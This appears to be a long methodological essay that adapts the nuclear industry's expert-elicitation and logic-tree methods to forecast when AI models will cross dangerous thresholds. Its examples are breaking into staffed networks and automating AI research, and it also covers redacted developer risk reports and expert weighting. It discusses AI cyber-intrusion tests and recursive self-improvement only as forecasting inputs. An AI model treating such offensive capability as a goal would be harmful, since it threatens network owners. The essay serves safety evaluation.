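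Redaction can also hide uncertainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version put the acceleration below a factor of 2. In the private version, the central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. The public therefore learned roughly where the central estimate was but nothing about the range. After reading the private version, METR wrote in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company's July models had plausibly already crossed its early warning threshold.

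Some of METR's other difficulties would also arise in a SSHAC study. Midway through METR's work, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. One METR employee had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the employee's work. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. It also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in the future if it criticized redactions.

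A sponsor could prepare for all this in the project plan, which would list the data each company has promised. The final report would record anything a company later withheld. The integration teams and the whole peer review panel would see the unredacted evidence under confidentiality agreements, since the panel can't vouch for reasoning it hasn't seen. Companies could ask the team to remove trade secrets from the report but would have no say over the weights.

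The team could also publish two forecasts, one based on public evidence alone and one based on all the evidence. If the public evidence gave a crossing probability of 40 percent and the full evidence gave 65 percent, readers would know how much the forecast depended on evidence they couldn't check. A company might object that competitors could learn something from the gap itself. Outsiders also still couldn't reproduce the second forecast, so it would meet NRC's documentation requirement only for reviewers with access to the full evidence.

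### The data workshop

A Level 3 study has three workshops. The first covers significant issues and available data. In it, resource experts explain how they obtained their data and its limits, and they leave the team to judge what the data imply for the hazard.

For the network question, AISI would present its Zero Energy results, including the setup error and the missing security team. Security firms could present records of how quickly their staff detect human intruders. Developers would report how their models' success rates change with the number of tokens, and METR would present its measurements of task length and acceleration. If a METR researcher went on to argue that AI will soon automate research, they would become a proponent, and the team lead should stop the presentation at that point.

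The workshop should also identify missing data while there is still time to collect them. NRC allows a study to hire specialists for this. Seismologists might commission new fieldwork, while an AI team could commission a more direct test, such as a trial of current models against Zero Energy with a security team on duty. The human defenders would make this more expensive than AISI's runs, but even a few attempts would be better evidence than another round of opinions.

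### Early results without the dates

The hazard analyst runs rough calculations before the data workshop so that the team knows from the start which assumptions matter. Seeing the results can anchor the experts, meaning that they start from those numbers and adjust them too little when new evidence arrives. NRC therefore recommends showing early results only in normalized form. The analyst divides every ground-motion value by the value from a base case and leaves the annual frequencies visible. The experts can then see that one assumption raises the hazard by, say, 40 percent, but not how strong the shaking is.

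An AI team could do the same with waiting times. Suppose that, to beat a staffed security team, a model needs a time horizon (the length of task it can complete) 20 times longer than today's. Suppose also that the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, AISI's estimate for cyber tasks. The analyst would set the wait in this base case to 1 and show only how other assumptions change it:

| Assumption changed | Wait relative to the base case |
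|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| Horizon doubles every 3.5 months | 0.74 |
| Horizon doubles every 7 months | 1.49 |
| Task needs a horizon 50 times longer, not 20 | 1.31 |

The results show that the team should work on both the growth rate and the difficulty of the task. They don't include a date, but anyone could work one out with a calculator, and AI experts have all seen published forecasts. Normalization will therefore protect an AI study less well than a seismic one, where the calculation is too complicated to do in one's head.

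NRC is especially worried about sponsors that have already chosen a reactor design, because the experts may drift toward a hazard estimate just below the level of shaking the design can withstand. A developer with a launch date would put similar pressure on an AI team. If the company plans to have its safeguards ready in mid-2028, the team shouldn't know that while it is building its forecasting models.

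### The models workshop

In the second workshop, proponents defend alternative models and the integration team looks for their weaknesses. NRC wants proponents of controversial models there as well as proponents of popular ones. An AI study should ask each proponent to bring a crossing probability for the exact question, year by year. None of the leading approaches forecasts break-ins to defended networks, so each proponent would have to explain how they derived that probability from what their model predicts.

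#### Longer and longer tasks

The simplest approach extrapolates METR's time horizons. METR originally found that the horizon on its tasks doubled every seven months. For models released in 2024 and 2025, *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis of the data, puts the doubling time at about 3.5 months, which means roughly a tenfold increase each year.

A proponent can point out that the method measures work that models actually complete, in units anyone can understand, and requires no opinion about how AI works. But a small change in the slope can reverse the answer. In the example above, a horizon 20 times longer is 4.3 doublings away. That takes 15 months at the fastest rate, 20 months at AISI's and 30 months at METR's original rate. Counting from December 2026, the first two periods end before the question's deadline at the end of 2028, and the third ends after it.

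The team should ask whether the recent speed of growth will continue, and whether task length is the right measure of difficulty when opponents resist. *METR Time Horizons* warns that METR's tasks cover only coding, which the laboratories have given special attention. The analysis also considers a scenario in which growth returns to the seven-month rate by the end of 2026.

#### Benchmarks and compute

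Other forecasters extrapolate an index of many benchmarks, or the computing power used in training. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress clearly accelerated on several measures around the time reasoning models appeared in 2024. Sarma and colleagues report that compute-based models and prediction markets both put the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) in the 2030s. They define AGI as AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level.

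Compute is attractive because it is partly predictable. Companies order chips and build data centers years ahead, and for several years performance has improved fairly regularly as they have used more computing power. Benchmarks are less dependable because leading ones often saturate within two years and test questions leak into training data. Epoch AI cautions that the acceleration may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to verify.

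The choice of AI models to include also matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, with no lasting change in the rate of progress. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI.) Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule out that reading. An integration team without access to internal data could easily give the single-jump reading too much weight.

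#### AI that speeds up AI research

Extrapolating a trend means assuming that its causes will stay much the same. That assumption may be wrong if AI is doing a growing share of the research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backward from METR's finding to estimate how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

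Capability, in this model, is the product of training compute and the algorithmic improvements that get more out of it. The growth rates of two multiplied quantities add:

g = g_a + g_c

If total growth doubles while compute grows as before, algorithmic progress must speed up by a factor of 2 + g_c/g_a, where g_a is the growth rate from algorithms and g_c is the growth rate from compute. That factor is 3 if algorithms and compute contributed equally before, and 2.5 if algorithms contributed twice as much as compute. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speedup and AI's share of it.

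Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labor L and experimental compute C matter equally, the rate of algorithmic progress is proportional to √(L × C). With C unchanged, making progress two to three times faster takes four to nine times as much labor. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra puts the current gain at around 10, but stresses that the true figure could be much higher or lower.

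The argument for a very early crossing is that better models speed up researchers, who then build even better models. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz quotes a separate extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and perhaps automates nearly all of it by the end of that year.

Most of this depends on the square root. If labor counted for a quarter of the result and compute for three-quarters, the same acceleration would need 16 to 81 times as much labor, which is hard to believe and would suggest that something else caused the acceleration. As support, Cotra cites informal reports from Anthropic staff of a twelvefold gain. But METR's (2026) May review of an earlier Anthropic report gave little weight to a staff survey because of its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of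 getting calibrated answers to such questions. The integration team should treat the twelvefold figure with the same caution.

#### Surveys of researchers

Surveys give much later dates. In the most recent large one that Sarma and colleagues found, by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey conducted one year before. The median date for full automation of labor was 2116, down from 2164.

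A survey's main advantage is its breadth, because it includes thousands of researchers who have no connection with the leading laboratories and may know of obstacles that benchmarks don't show. It also doesn't depend on a single model or recent trend. But the 69-year gap between the two medians is hard to explain by differences between the events alone, and rewording a question about the same event can move the answer by 10 to 15 years. Grace and colleagues also asked their questions in 2023, before reasoning models existed. A proponent who wanted a survey to have much weight in 2026 would need to run a new one that states the exact threshold in the question.

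#### Bottlenecks

A proponent of bottlenecks would argue that speeding up one part of the work does little if another part can't keep pace. Thomas Kwa of METR considers a case where tasks other than coding are a strict bottleneck. If researchers spend half their time on those tasks, coding ten times faster speeds up the whole job only about 1.8 times, and even instant coding would only double the speed. Experiments also take time on scarce chips, and good ideas may get harder to find. On the network question, defenders' use of AI could be another bottleneck.

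METR's assessment partly supports this view. AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, and the acceleration across all developers was only a factor of 1.4. But METR also saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding. Forecasters who expected little acceleration have also done badly so far. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt predicted a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 for 2026, well below METR's central estimate.

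The proponents will rely partly on each other's work. Epoch AI uses METR's time horizons as one of its measures of acceleration, and Cotra starts from METR's estimate, which relies partly on an index modeled on Epoch AI's. If three of these models point to 2028, their agreement counts as fewer than three independent pieces of evidence. The team needs to trace which data each model uses before it sets the weights.

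### Working meetings and other guards against bias

The team builds most of its model in closed working meetings. NRC suggests at least four, and a member of the peer review panel observes each one. The AI teams might use one before the models workshop to sort the data, and two afterward to decide which models to keep and to draft the logic tree.

Anchoring is one of several biases the team lead has to watch for. Overconfident experts give ranges that are too narrow, so the lead asks what could make the true answer fall outside them. Experts also favor whatever is recent or familiar. An AI team meeting in December 2026 would have the Zero Energy results fresh in mind, and the lead should ask for technical reasons to give them more weight than older tests. A vivid story can seem more likely than it is. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of AI taking over AI research, is easy to picture, but every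 added detail makes the exact sequence less probable. Experts may also leave their assumptions unstated. One might assume that chip supplies keep growing, and another that governments won't restrict training. The lead should have both write them down.

NRC states that the most effective remedy is to make experts aware of these biases and encourage them to resist them. That seems optimistic, and NRC concedes that its brief account probably doesn't reflect the latest research. The procedural safeguards look stronger. Everyone receives all the data, rival authors attend in person, and the team has to justify the models it leaves out as well as the ones it keeps. NRC also advises the team not to write up its preliminary models in detail, because people who have spent weeks on a chapter are reluctant to change its conclusions.

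### The feedback workshop and the closure letter

In the third workshop, the integration team presents its preliminary models, and the panel questions the team about them directly for the first time. The hazard analyst shows which branches affect the result most, so that the team can spend its remaining time on those.

An AI team would remove each forecasting model in turn and show how much the crossing probability changes. The panel might ask why the tree has no branch on which progress stalls, or whether the team gave time horizons a high weight only because the data were easy to get. If the forecast depended on the assumption that a staffed network needs a horizon 20 times longer, the panel might also ask the security specialists to defend it.

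The team must then hold at least one working meeting to revise its models. It briefs the panel on the final version before the analyst runs the last calculations. NRC added this briefing so that the panel can raise objections before the team writes a long report. In an AI study, the briefing would also be the time to agree on how the report will describe evidence the public can't see.

The panel reviews the draft report and writes its closure letter after the final version is out. In the letter, the panel states whether the study met the requirements of its level and whether the team adequately defended and documented its technical judgments. Panel members can approve a forecast they disagree with, provided the team has justified its reasoning. For example, a member who expects the crossing in 2035 can approve a study that puts most of the probability before 2029. The panel judges the reasons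 for each weight but doesn't judge the weight itself in detail.

If the panel answers no to either question, the study has failed as a SSHAC study. A favorable letter doesn't bind the regulator, which may accept the study, accept it with exceptions or reject it. An AI study might have no regulator to submit to, and its sponsor would then need to name in the project plan who will decide whether to accept it.

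## Building the logic tree and computing the forecast

In its working meetings, the integration team arranges the models it has kept into a logic tree. The tree has a node for each question the team can't settle, such as how fast AI is improving, and a branch at that node for each defensible answer. Each branch has a weight, and the weights at a node sum to 1. Choosing one branch at every node gives a path through the tree, and each path is a complete forecasting model.

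A path's weight is the product of the weights along it. If a path takes a branch with weight 0.5 and then one with weight 0.3, its weight is 0.15. The weights of all the paths also sum to 1. The analyst computes a separate forecast for each path and takes the weighted average:

F(t) = Σ wᵢ Fᵢ(t)

Here Fᵢ(t) is the crossing probability by date t on path i, wᵢ is the weight of that path, and F(t) is the mean forecast.

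### A tree with six paths

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the best AI model has a time horizon of 20 hours, and the team wants to know when a model will be able to break into a network defended by a staffed security team. The first node is the time horizon a model would need to do this. The team considers two values, 160 hours and 2,560 hours, and gives each a weight of 0.5. The horizon would have to double three times to reach 160 hours, or seven times to reach 2,560. The second node is how long each doubling takes: 8 months (weight 0.2), 4 months (0.5) or 2 months (0.3).

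Multiplying the number of doublings by the doubling time gives each path's median crossing time. Even if a path is right, the crossing could come earlier or later, because companies release models at irregular intervals and some models land above or below the trend. The analyst represents this aleatory variability with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the crossing time follows a bell curve. The standard deviation is 0.3 in log time. For a path with a median of 12 months, this means about a two-thirds chance that the crossing comes between 9 and 16 months from now. The crossing probability on path i is

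Fᵢ(t) = Φ(ln(t/mᵢ) / 0.3)

where mᵢ is the path's median and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

| Horizon required | Doubling time | Weight | Median crossing | Crossed by 12 months | Crossed by 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 hours | 8 months | 0.10 | 24 months | 1% | 50% |
| 160 hours | 4 months | 0.25 | 12 months | 50% | 99% |
| 160 hours | 2 months | 0.15 | 6 months | 99% | 100% |
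| 2,560 hours | 8 months | 0.10 | 56 months | 0% | 0.2% |
| 2,560 hours | 4 months | 0.25 | 28 months | 0.2% | 30% |
| 2,560 hours | 2 months | 0.15 | 14 months | 30% | 96% |
| Mean | | 1.00 | | 32% | 67% |

On the third path, for example, ln(12/6)/0.3 is 2.31, and Φ(2.31) is 0.99. The path contributes 0.15 × 0.99, or about 15 percentage points, which is nearly half of the mean forecast for 12 months.

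To find the fractiles, the analyst sorts the paths by their forecasts and adds up the weights, starting with the lowest forecast. At 12 months, the three lowest paths give 1 percent or less and have a total weight of 0.45. The next path gives 30 percent and brings the total to 0.60, so the 50 percent fractile (the median) is 30 percent. The 5 percent fractile is about 0 and the 95 percent fractile is 99 percent. The mean is 32 percent, but nearly half the weight is on models in which a crossing within a year is almost impossible, and 15 percent is on a model in which it is almost certain.

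With so few paths, a small change in the weights can make the fractiles jump. If the team moved 0.06 of weight from the path that gives 50 percent to the one that gives 1 percent, the mean would fall by only 3 points, but the median would drop from 30 percent to 1 percent. The mean and median can also be far apart. At 24 months the median is 96 percent and the mean is 67 percent, because the slow paths pull down the mean but barely affect the median. The choice of which to act on is up to the people who use the forecast.

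### What a weight means

The formula for the mean comes from the law of total probability, which requires the branches at a node to be mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive, meaning that exactly one of them must be true. Bommer and Scherbaum (2008), in *The Use and Misuse of Logic Trees in Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, doubted that hazard studies meet this requirement in practice.

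*Philosophical aspects of probabilistic seismic hazard analysis (PSHA)* (Zanetti, Chiffi and Petrini, 2023) explains why it is difficult to make the branches of a logic tree mutually exclusive and exhaustive. Different values of one parameter exclude each other, but two whole models may share most of their content even if their equations look different. "Exhaustive" can mean that the tree includes every possible value, or only every model that scientists recognize. Zanetti, Chiffi and Petrini find the first meaning more natural for parameters and the second for models. The two requirements also conflict, because each model that the team adds to make the tree more complete may overlap with the others.

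The six-path tree fails if each weight is read literally, as the probability that a branch is true. The doubling time could be three months, and it is unlikely to stay constant for years, so every weight at the doubling-time node would have to be close to zero.

Musson (2012), in *On the nature of logic trees in probabilistic seismic hazard assessment*, accepts that models are never true and argues that a weight is the probability that a model is the best of those considered. Exactly one branch must be the best, so the weights can obey the rules of probability. But the best model on the list could still be a poor one. An expert might be sure that the second path in the table is the best of the six and still think the true chance of a crossing within 12 months is well below the 50 percent that path gives, perhaps because no path allows for a shortage of chips. Under this interpretation, the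 mean is reliable only if the best branch is also roughly right.

Marzocchi, Taroni and Selva, in *Accounting for Epistemic Uncertainty in PSHA*, object to the mean itself, using coins as an example. Tim has two biased coins, which land heads 40 and 30 percent of the time. Tom has three, which land heads 70, 70 and 80 percent of the time. If someone randomly picks a boy and then one of his coins before every toss, heads will come up 54 percent of the time in the long run. The weights are then ordinary probabilities and the mean is a real frequency. A hazard study is more like picking one coin without looking at it and tossing it forever. The long-run frequency will then be 30, 40, 70 or 80 percent, not the mean of 54 percent.

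Proponents of ensemble modeling conclude that the mean hazard is not the true hazard, and that the weights no longer have a specific probabilistic meaning once analysts use the full distribution of results. They treat the paths through the logic tree as a sample from a wider distribution of expert opinion and try to estimate that distribution. In their view, a weight should depend partly on how closely a model's results correlate with those of other models.

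The objection is weaker for a single AI threshold, which is crossed only once. Someone who has to bet on one toss of the unknown coin should still use 54 percent. But the objection applies fully if a government uses the same tree to forecast ten thresholds. If the horizon really doubles every two months, the forecasts will tend to be too late for all ten, and the errors won't cancel out.

Since 2005, seismologists have intensely debated what the weights mean, according to OpenQuake's *Logic trees*, part of the manual for a hazard calculation program. NRC takes the practical position that a weight reflects the team's relative confidence in a branch, and that weights must sum to 1 because the analyst will later treat them as probabilities. An AI team could adopt Musson's definition and add a check. Once the analyst has computed the mean, each member would say whether they accept that figure,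 here 32 percent, as their own probability. If several don't, the tree probably leaves out something they believe.

Even with an agreed definition, experts find it hard to weigh a dozen models at once. *The Quantification of Consistent Subjective Logic Tree Branch Weights for PSHA* (Runge and Scherbaum, 2012) proposes asking them to compare a few models at a time, then deriving a consistent set of weights from their answers.

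### Finding out what to study next

A sensitivity analysis shows how much each node affects the result. The analyst fixes one node at a single branch, keeps the usual weights at the other, and recomputes the mean. At 12 months the six-path tree gives:

| Node fixed | Branch | Mean crossing probability |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | | 32% |
| Horizon required | 160 hours | 55% |
| Horizon required | 2,560 hours | 9% |
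| Doubling time | 8 months | 0.5% |
| Doubling time | 4 months | 25% |
| Doubling time | 2 months | 65% |

The doubling time can move the forecast by 64 points and the required horizon by 46, which suggests that the team should study growth first. But that comparison ignores the weights, and the 8-month branch has a weight of only 0.2. NRC therefore also illustrates a second measure, the share of the total variance that comes from each node. The variance of the six forecasts around the mean is

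Σ wᵢ (Fᵢ − F)² = 0.120

For the required horizon, the same calculation with the two fixed-branch results gives 0.5 × (0.55 − 0.32)² + 0.5 × (0.09 − 0.32)², or about 0.052, which is 43 percent of the total. The doubling time accounts for 45 percent. The other 12 percent comes from the combination of the two, because fast growth makes more difference when the required horizon is short.

Because the two nodes contribute almost equally to the variance, the team should consider which question it can answer sooner. It could pay skilled human testers to attack a staffed network and time them, which might take a few weeks. It has to wait for new models to learn the doubling time. If the trial clearly supported a required horizon of 160 hours, the forecast for 12 months would rise to 55 percent, and a developer without safeguards would need to put them in place quickly. For a developer planning two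 years ahead, the doubling time deserves more attention, since at 24 months it accounts for nearly half of the variance and the required horizon for 38 percent.

University of South Florida's *Forecasting lava flows with a logic tree* recommends experiments of this kind for volcanic hazard, to help decide where to spend time and resources. NRC wants the team to use the results only to set priorities. The team should not remove a defensible branch because it produces an inconvenient number.

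The analysis can also show when the weights aren't worth arguing about. *Toward a ground-motion logic tree for probabilistic seismic hazard assessment in Europe* (Delavaud et al., 2012) found that the weights had a smaller influence on the hazard once the experts had chosen the models. The six-path tree behaves similarly. Swapping the weights of the fastest and slowest doubling times lowers the mean at 12 months from 32 to 26 percent. Removing the fastest doubling time and scaling up the other two weights lowers it to 18 percent.

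### A logic tree for the British power grid

Volcanologists and tsunami researchers already use the framework of seismic hazard analysis. *Probabilistic Frequency Hazard Analysis* (Todowede, 2026) applies it outside geology, to the frequency of Britain's electricity grid. Todowede works for Britain's electricity system operator but wrote the paper as an individual. The grid runs at 50 Hz, and its frequency falls when a power station or an undersea cable suddenly fails. In August 2019 a wind farm and a gas plant failed at almost the same time, the frequency dropped to 48.8 Hz, and about a million customers lost power.

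In this model the failures correspond to earthquakes, and the lost megawatts correspond to magnitude. An equation for the resulting drop in frequency does the job of a ground-motion model. The calculation adds up 51 individual sources of failure, along with some pairs that could fail together, and gives the yearly rate at which the frequency falls below each level. The logic tree has six nodes:

| Node | Branches, with weights in brackets |
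|---|---|
| Model of the frequency drop | simple equation (0.40), detailed simulation (0.60) |
| Size of the random scatter | 0.20 (0.25), 0.296 (0.50), 0.40 (0.25) |
| Correction for bias in the simple equation | 0.30 (0.30), 0.37 (0.40), 0.50 (0.30) |
| Statistical model of when failures occur | Poisson (0.70), compound (0.30) |
| Share of contracted fast reserve power delivered | 0.70 (0.25), 0.85 (0.50), 0.95 (0.25) |
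| Effectiveness of automatic customer disconnection | 0.70 (0.25), 0.85 (0.50), 0.95 (0.25) |

Multiplying the numbers of branches at each node gives 324 paths. They can produce at most 216 different results, because the bias-correction branches don't affect paths that use the detailed simulation, which needs no correction.

The second node shows how to handle uncertainty about the size of aleatory variability. The scatter is aleatory, but its size is uncertain, so the possible sizes get their own branches. The 0.3 in the six-path tree should have branches too.

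The weights also show that it is hard to interpret a weight as the probability that a model is true. Todowede replayed 283 real incidents through both models of the frequency drop. Before correction, the simple equation's average error was about four times the simulation's. Todowede still gave the simple equation a weight of 0.40, as an independent check on the simulation. That may be a sensible reason, but it is different from thinking that the equation has a 40 percent chance of being right, or even of being the better of the two.

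For a fall below 49.2 Hz, the mean rate is 0.213 a year, or once in 4.7 years. The 5 and 95 percent fractiles are 0.023 and 1.22, a factor of 53 apart. Todowede varied one node at a time and found that the size of the scatter changed the rate by a factor of 2.9 and the choice of model by a factor of 2.4, while the bias correction did not change it. Yet Todowede attributes most of the width of the band to the bias correction. Its influence did not show up in the sensitivity test because the test started from a central path that used the simulation, where the correction has no effect. NRC warns that a node with little influence in isolation may matter in combination with others. An AI team should therefore test a node by averaging over the rest of the tree, as the six-path example does, rather than by following a single path.

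Todowede's mean for 49.2 Hz is within a factor of 1.54 of the system operator's official estimate, which uses a different method. Of the three levels, only 49.5 Hz had more than one recorded event to check the forecasts against. Between 2014 and 2026 the frequency fell below that level twice, or 0.167 times a year. The mean forecast was 2.26 a year and the official estimate was 2.85, so the two methods were close to each other but far above the record. Even the 5 percent fractile of the forecast, 0.52, was three times the observed rate. Todowede suggests that the models may be too conservative, that the grid may have changed, or that events may be counted differently in the model and the records.

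The study shows that the mathematics transfers fairly easily to a new field. But it isn't a precedent for the rest of the SSHAC process, since Todowede reports no expert panel, workshops or peer review panel. Todowede also had hundreds of incidents to calibrate the model, whereas an AI team would have no comparable data for a threshold that nobody has crossed.

### How trees go wrong

#### Overlapping and missing branches

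Suppose three forecasters propose doubling times of 8, 4 and 2 months, and the team weights them equally. With the required horizon split evenly as before, the mean at 12 months is 30 percent. A fourth forecaster then analyzes the same data as the third and also gets 2 months. If the team now weights all four forecasts equally, the mean rises to 39 percent, even though there is no new evidence about AI.

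NRC points out that weighting many published models doesn't necessarily produce a broad range of results, and makes it hard to see how the weights affect the answer. Several seismic projects have instead used a "backbone", a single model that the team scales up and down to make the branches. This makes it clear which weights apply to higher or lower levels of shaking. The doubling-time node works the same way, using one exponential trend with three different doubling times.

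A backbone can leave out possibilities that don't fit its shape. All six paths assume steady growth, so the tree implies that the crossing is certain to happen eventually. If the team gave a weight of 0.1 to a branch on which progress stalls below 160 hours, the mean probability would fall from 32 to 29 percent at 12 months and from 67 to 60 percent at 24 months, and would never rise above 90 percent. Adding a branch on which AI speeds up its own development would raise the mean.

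According to Bommer (2012), in *Challenges of Building Logic Trees for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, the branches and weights together must represent an underlying continuous distribution. The required horizon could lie between 160 and 2,560 hours, so having branches only at those two values leaves a gap. Adding a branch at 640 hours with a weight of 0.5, and giving the other two 0.25 each, lowers the mean at 12 months to 28 percent. The team can easily add such branches once it notices the gap, but it can't add a model that no expert has thought of.

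#### Linked nodes treated as independent

Multiplying the weights 0.5 and 0.3 is correct only if the required horizon doesn't depend on the doubling time. It may depend on it, because companies may be achieving fast growth by training models on neat, well-specified tasks, and a long horizon on those tasks would help less against human defenders. The team might then put a weight of 0.8 on the 2,560-hour requirement if the doubling time is 2 months, 0.5 if it is 4 months and 0.05 if it is 8 months. Each requirement still has an overall weight of 0.5, but the mean at 12 months falls from 32 to 26 percent, and the mean at 24 months rises from 67 to 71 percent.

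Livermore's first study made a similar mistake when it let the two parameters of the Gutenberg–Richter line vary independently. To avoid it, the team lead should ask for a separate set of weights on the required horizon for each doubling time.

Nodes that start out independent can also become dependent as evidence arrives. If 12 months pass without a crossing, the analyst should multiply each path's weight by the probability of no crossing on that path, then rescale the weights so that they sum to 1. The path with a 160-hour requirement and a 2-month doubling time falls from 0.15 to 0.002, because a crossing was almost certain by then on that path. The path with the same doubling time and a 2,560-hour requirement stays at about 0.15, but with an 8-month doubling time the two requirements still have nearly equal weights. No single pair of weights for the required horizon fits both doubling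 times, so from then on the analyst has to keep a weight for each path.

#### Scatter counted twice

The standard deviation of 0.3 should cover only the scatter that would remain if the team knew the doubling time. Measuring how far past AI milestones fell from one average trend line would give too large a figure, because part of that scatter comes from changes in the growth rate, which the doubling-time branches already represent.

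In the six-path tree, the doubling-time branches have a standard deviation of 0.485 in log time. If the analyst's figure included all of that spread, it would be √(0.3² + 0.485²), or about 0.57. The mean probability at 12 months would rise only from 32 to 35 percent, but the probability of a crossing within three months would rise by a factor of 12, from 0.16 to 1.9 percent. The error would matter most to anyone using the forecast to judge whether a crossing is imminent.

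Todowede had to avoid a related error, counting fast reserve power twice. Both the detailed grid simulation and another part of the calculation allowed for this power, so Todowede turned off the allowance in the other part on every path that used the simulation.

#### Token weights

NRC recommends removing a model that the team considers indefensible and documenting the reason, rather than giving it a token weight to avoid an argument with its author. It objects to token weights because they can change the result in unforeseen ways, defeat the purpose of evaluating the models, and add paths to the calculation. Suppose a team gives a weight of 0.02 to an indefensible model that puts the crossing about one month away. The mean probability at three months rises from 0.16 percent to 2.2 percent, and nearly all of it comes from that model.

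A team that thinks a very fast scenario is defensible but unlikely should include it as a branch, even with a weight of 0.02, and must be prepared to justify both the branch and its weight.

#### Trees too large to review

Each node multiplies the number of paths. PEGASOS, a Level 4 study of Swiss nuclear plants, had 10²⁶ combinations of branches. A computer would take about 3 trillion years to evaluate them all at a million per second. Very large trees are almost unavoidable at Level 4 because the facilitator combines the experts' separate trees.

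NRC warns that a large tree gives the analyst more chances to make a mistake when entering it into the software, and that slow calculations limit how many sensitivity tests the team can run. It prefers to address these problems with more checking, more time in the schedule and more computing power. Some projects have instead "pruned" branches that had little influence, giving their weight to others, or "pinched" similar branches into one. NRC discourages both, because the team is responsible for the model and might no longer recognize it as its own. If the tree has to be simplified, the integration team should decide how, after testing the branches separately and in combination.

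Another option is to replace a complicated tree with a smaller one that reproduces its distribution. The analyst has to run the full tree at least once to be sure that the smaller one gives the same fractiles, and if the smaller tree merges two nodes, nobody can test them separately. When speed is the only problem, NRC prefers to simplify the calculation rather than the tree, for example by dropping fine detail about distant earthquakes after checking that it doesn't affect the result.

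The main limit on the size of an AI team's tree is how many weights people can review. Computing time would rarely be a problem, because each path in a tree like the one above needs only one formula. Eight independent nodes with three branches each give 6,561 paths but only 24 weights to justify. If the weights at every node depended on all the choices before it, there would be 9,840 weights, and no panel could examine the reasons for each. A team should therefore link nodes only where it has a specific reason to think one affects another.

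Before the final calculation, the team summarizes the nodes, branches and weights in a hazard input document. The document gives the analyst everything needed to run the tree without interpreting anything, and the reasons for the team's choices go in the main report. NRC recommends that team members check and endorse the document before the analyst starts. An outsider can then use it to check the calculation.

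## Weighting and combining the experts

A logic tree gives weights to models. If several experts each produce a forecast, someone also has to decide how much each forecast should count.

SSHAC studies don't score their experts. A Level 3 team agrees on one set of weights by debating them. A Level 4 facilitator makes sure that the experts all see the same data and face the same challenges, and can then reasonably weight them equally. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on risk, proposed scoring experts with a "classical model", in which they answer some questions whose answers the organizers can check, and those who do well get more weight.

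### What the averaging rule does to an outlier

Suppose three experts give crossing probabilities of 1, 10 and 60 percent for the same date. Their arithmetic mean is about 24 percent. Another common rule takes the geometric mean of the odds, p/(1 − p). The odds here are 0.0101, 0.111 and 1.5, and the cube root of their product is 0.119, which converts back to a probability of about 11 percent. A developer that had decided to install safeguards once the probability passed 20 percent would install them if it used the arithmetic mean, but not if it used the geometric mean of the odds.

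| Rule | 1%, 10%, 60% | Lowest forecast falls to 0.01% | Highest forecast rises to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 24% | 23% | 35% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 11% | 2.5% | 22% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The arithmetic mean depends mostly on the highest forecast, which accounts for 20 of the 24 points. One ground-motion expert could raise Livermore's mean hazard in the same way. The geometric mean is very sensitive to forecasts near zero, and a single forecast of exactly zero makes it zero whatever the other experts answer.

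The right rule for combining the experts' answers depends on why they disagree. If each expert relies on a different model and one of the models is roughly right, the arithmetic mean follows from the law of total probability, as it does in a logic tree. If they all have the same evidence and differ only through random errors of judgment, there is less reason to let one high answer dominate the result.

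Supporters of geometric averaging also point out that it gives the same result whether the experts update on new evidence before averaging or the team updates the average afterwards. Suppose new evidence is four times as likely if the crossing is coming as if it isn't. The three experts should move to 4, 31 and 86 percent, and the geometric average is 32 percent in either order. The arithmetic mean is 40 percent if the experts update first and 55 percent if the team averages first. This discrepancy disappears if the team also gives more weight to the experts who found the evidence less surprising, which is how the analyst reweights the paths of a logic tree. An AI team that already uses a logic tree should therefore probably keep the arithmetic mean and publish the individual forecasts beside it.

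Averaging dates is riskier. Suppose one expert is 90 percent sure that the crossing will come between 2027 and 2029, and another is 90 percent sure that it will come between 2035 and 2041. Averaging the ends of their ranges gives 2031 to 2035, a period that both experts consider very unlikely. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports that this kind of averaging tends to produce overconfident results. In 18 of 33 expert studies, a statistical test at the 5 percent level rejected the averaged ranges as inaccurate.

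### Cooke's classical model

The organizers first write seed questions from the experts' own field. The organizers know the answers, or soon will, but the experts don't. Each expert answers every seed question and every real question with three numbers, usually the 5, 50 and 95 percent quantiles. An expert who answers 40, 50 and 60 for a benchmark score thinks there is a 5 percent chance of a score below 40, a 45 percent chance of one between 40 and 50, and so on.

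The three numbers divide the possible answers into four intervals. If the expert is well calibrated, about 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent of the true answers should fall in them. Call these expected shares pᵢ and the observed shares sᵢ. The analyst measures the mismatch as

I(s, p) = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

and, for N seed questions, computes the calibration score

C = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2N × I(s, p))

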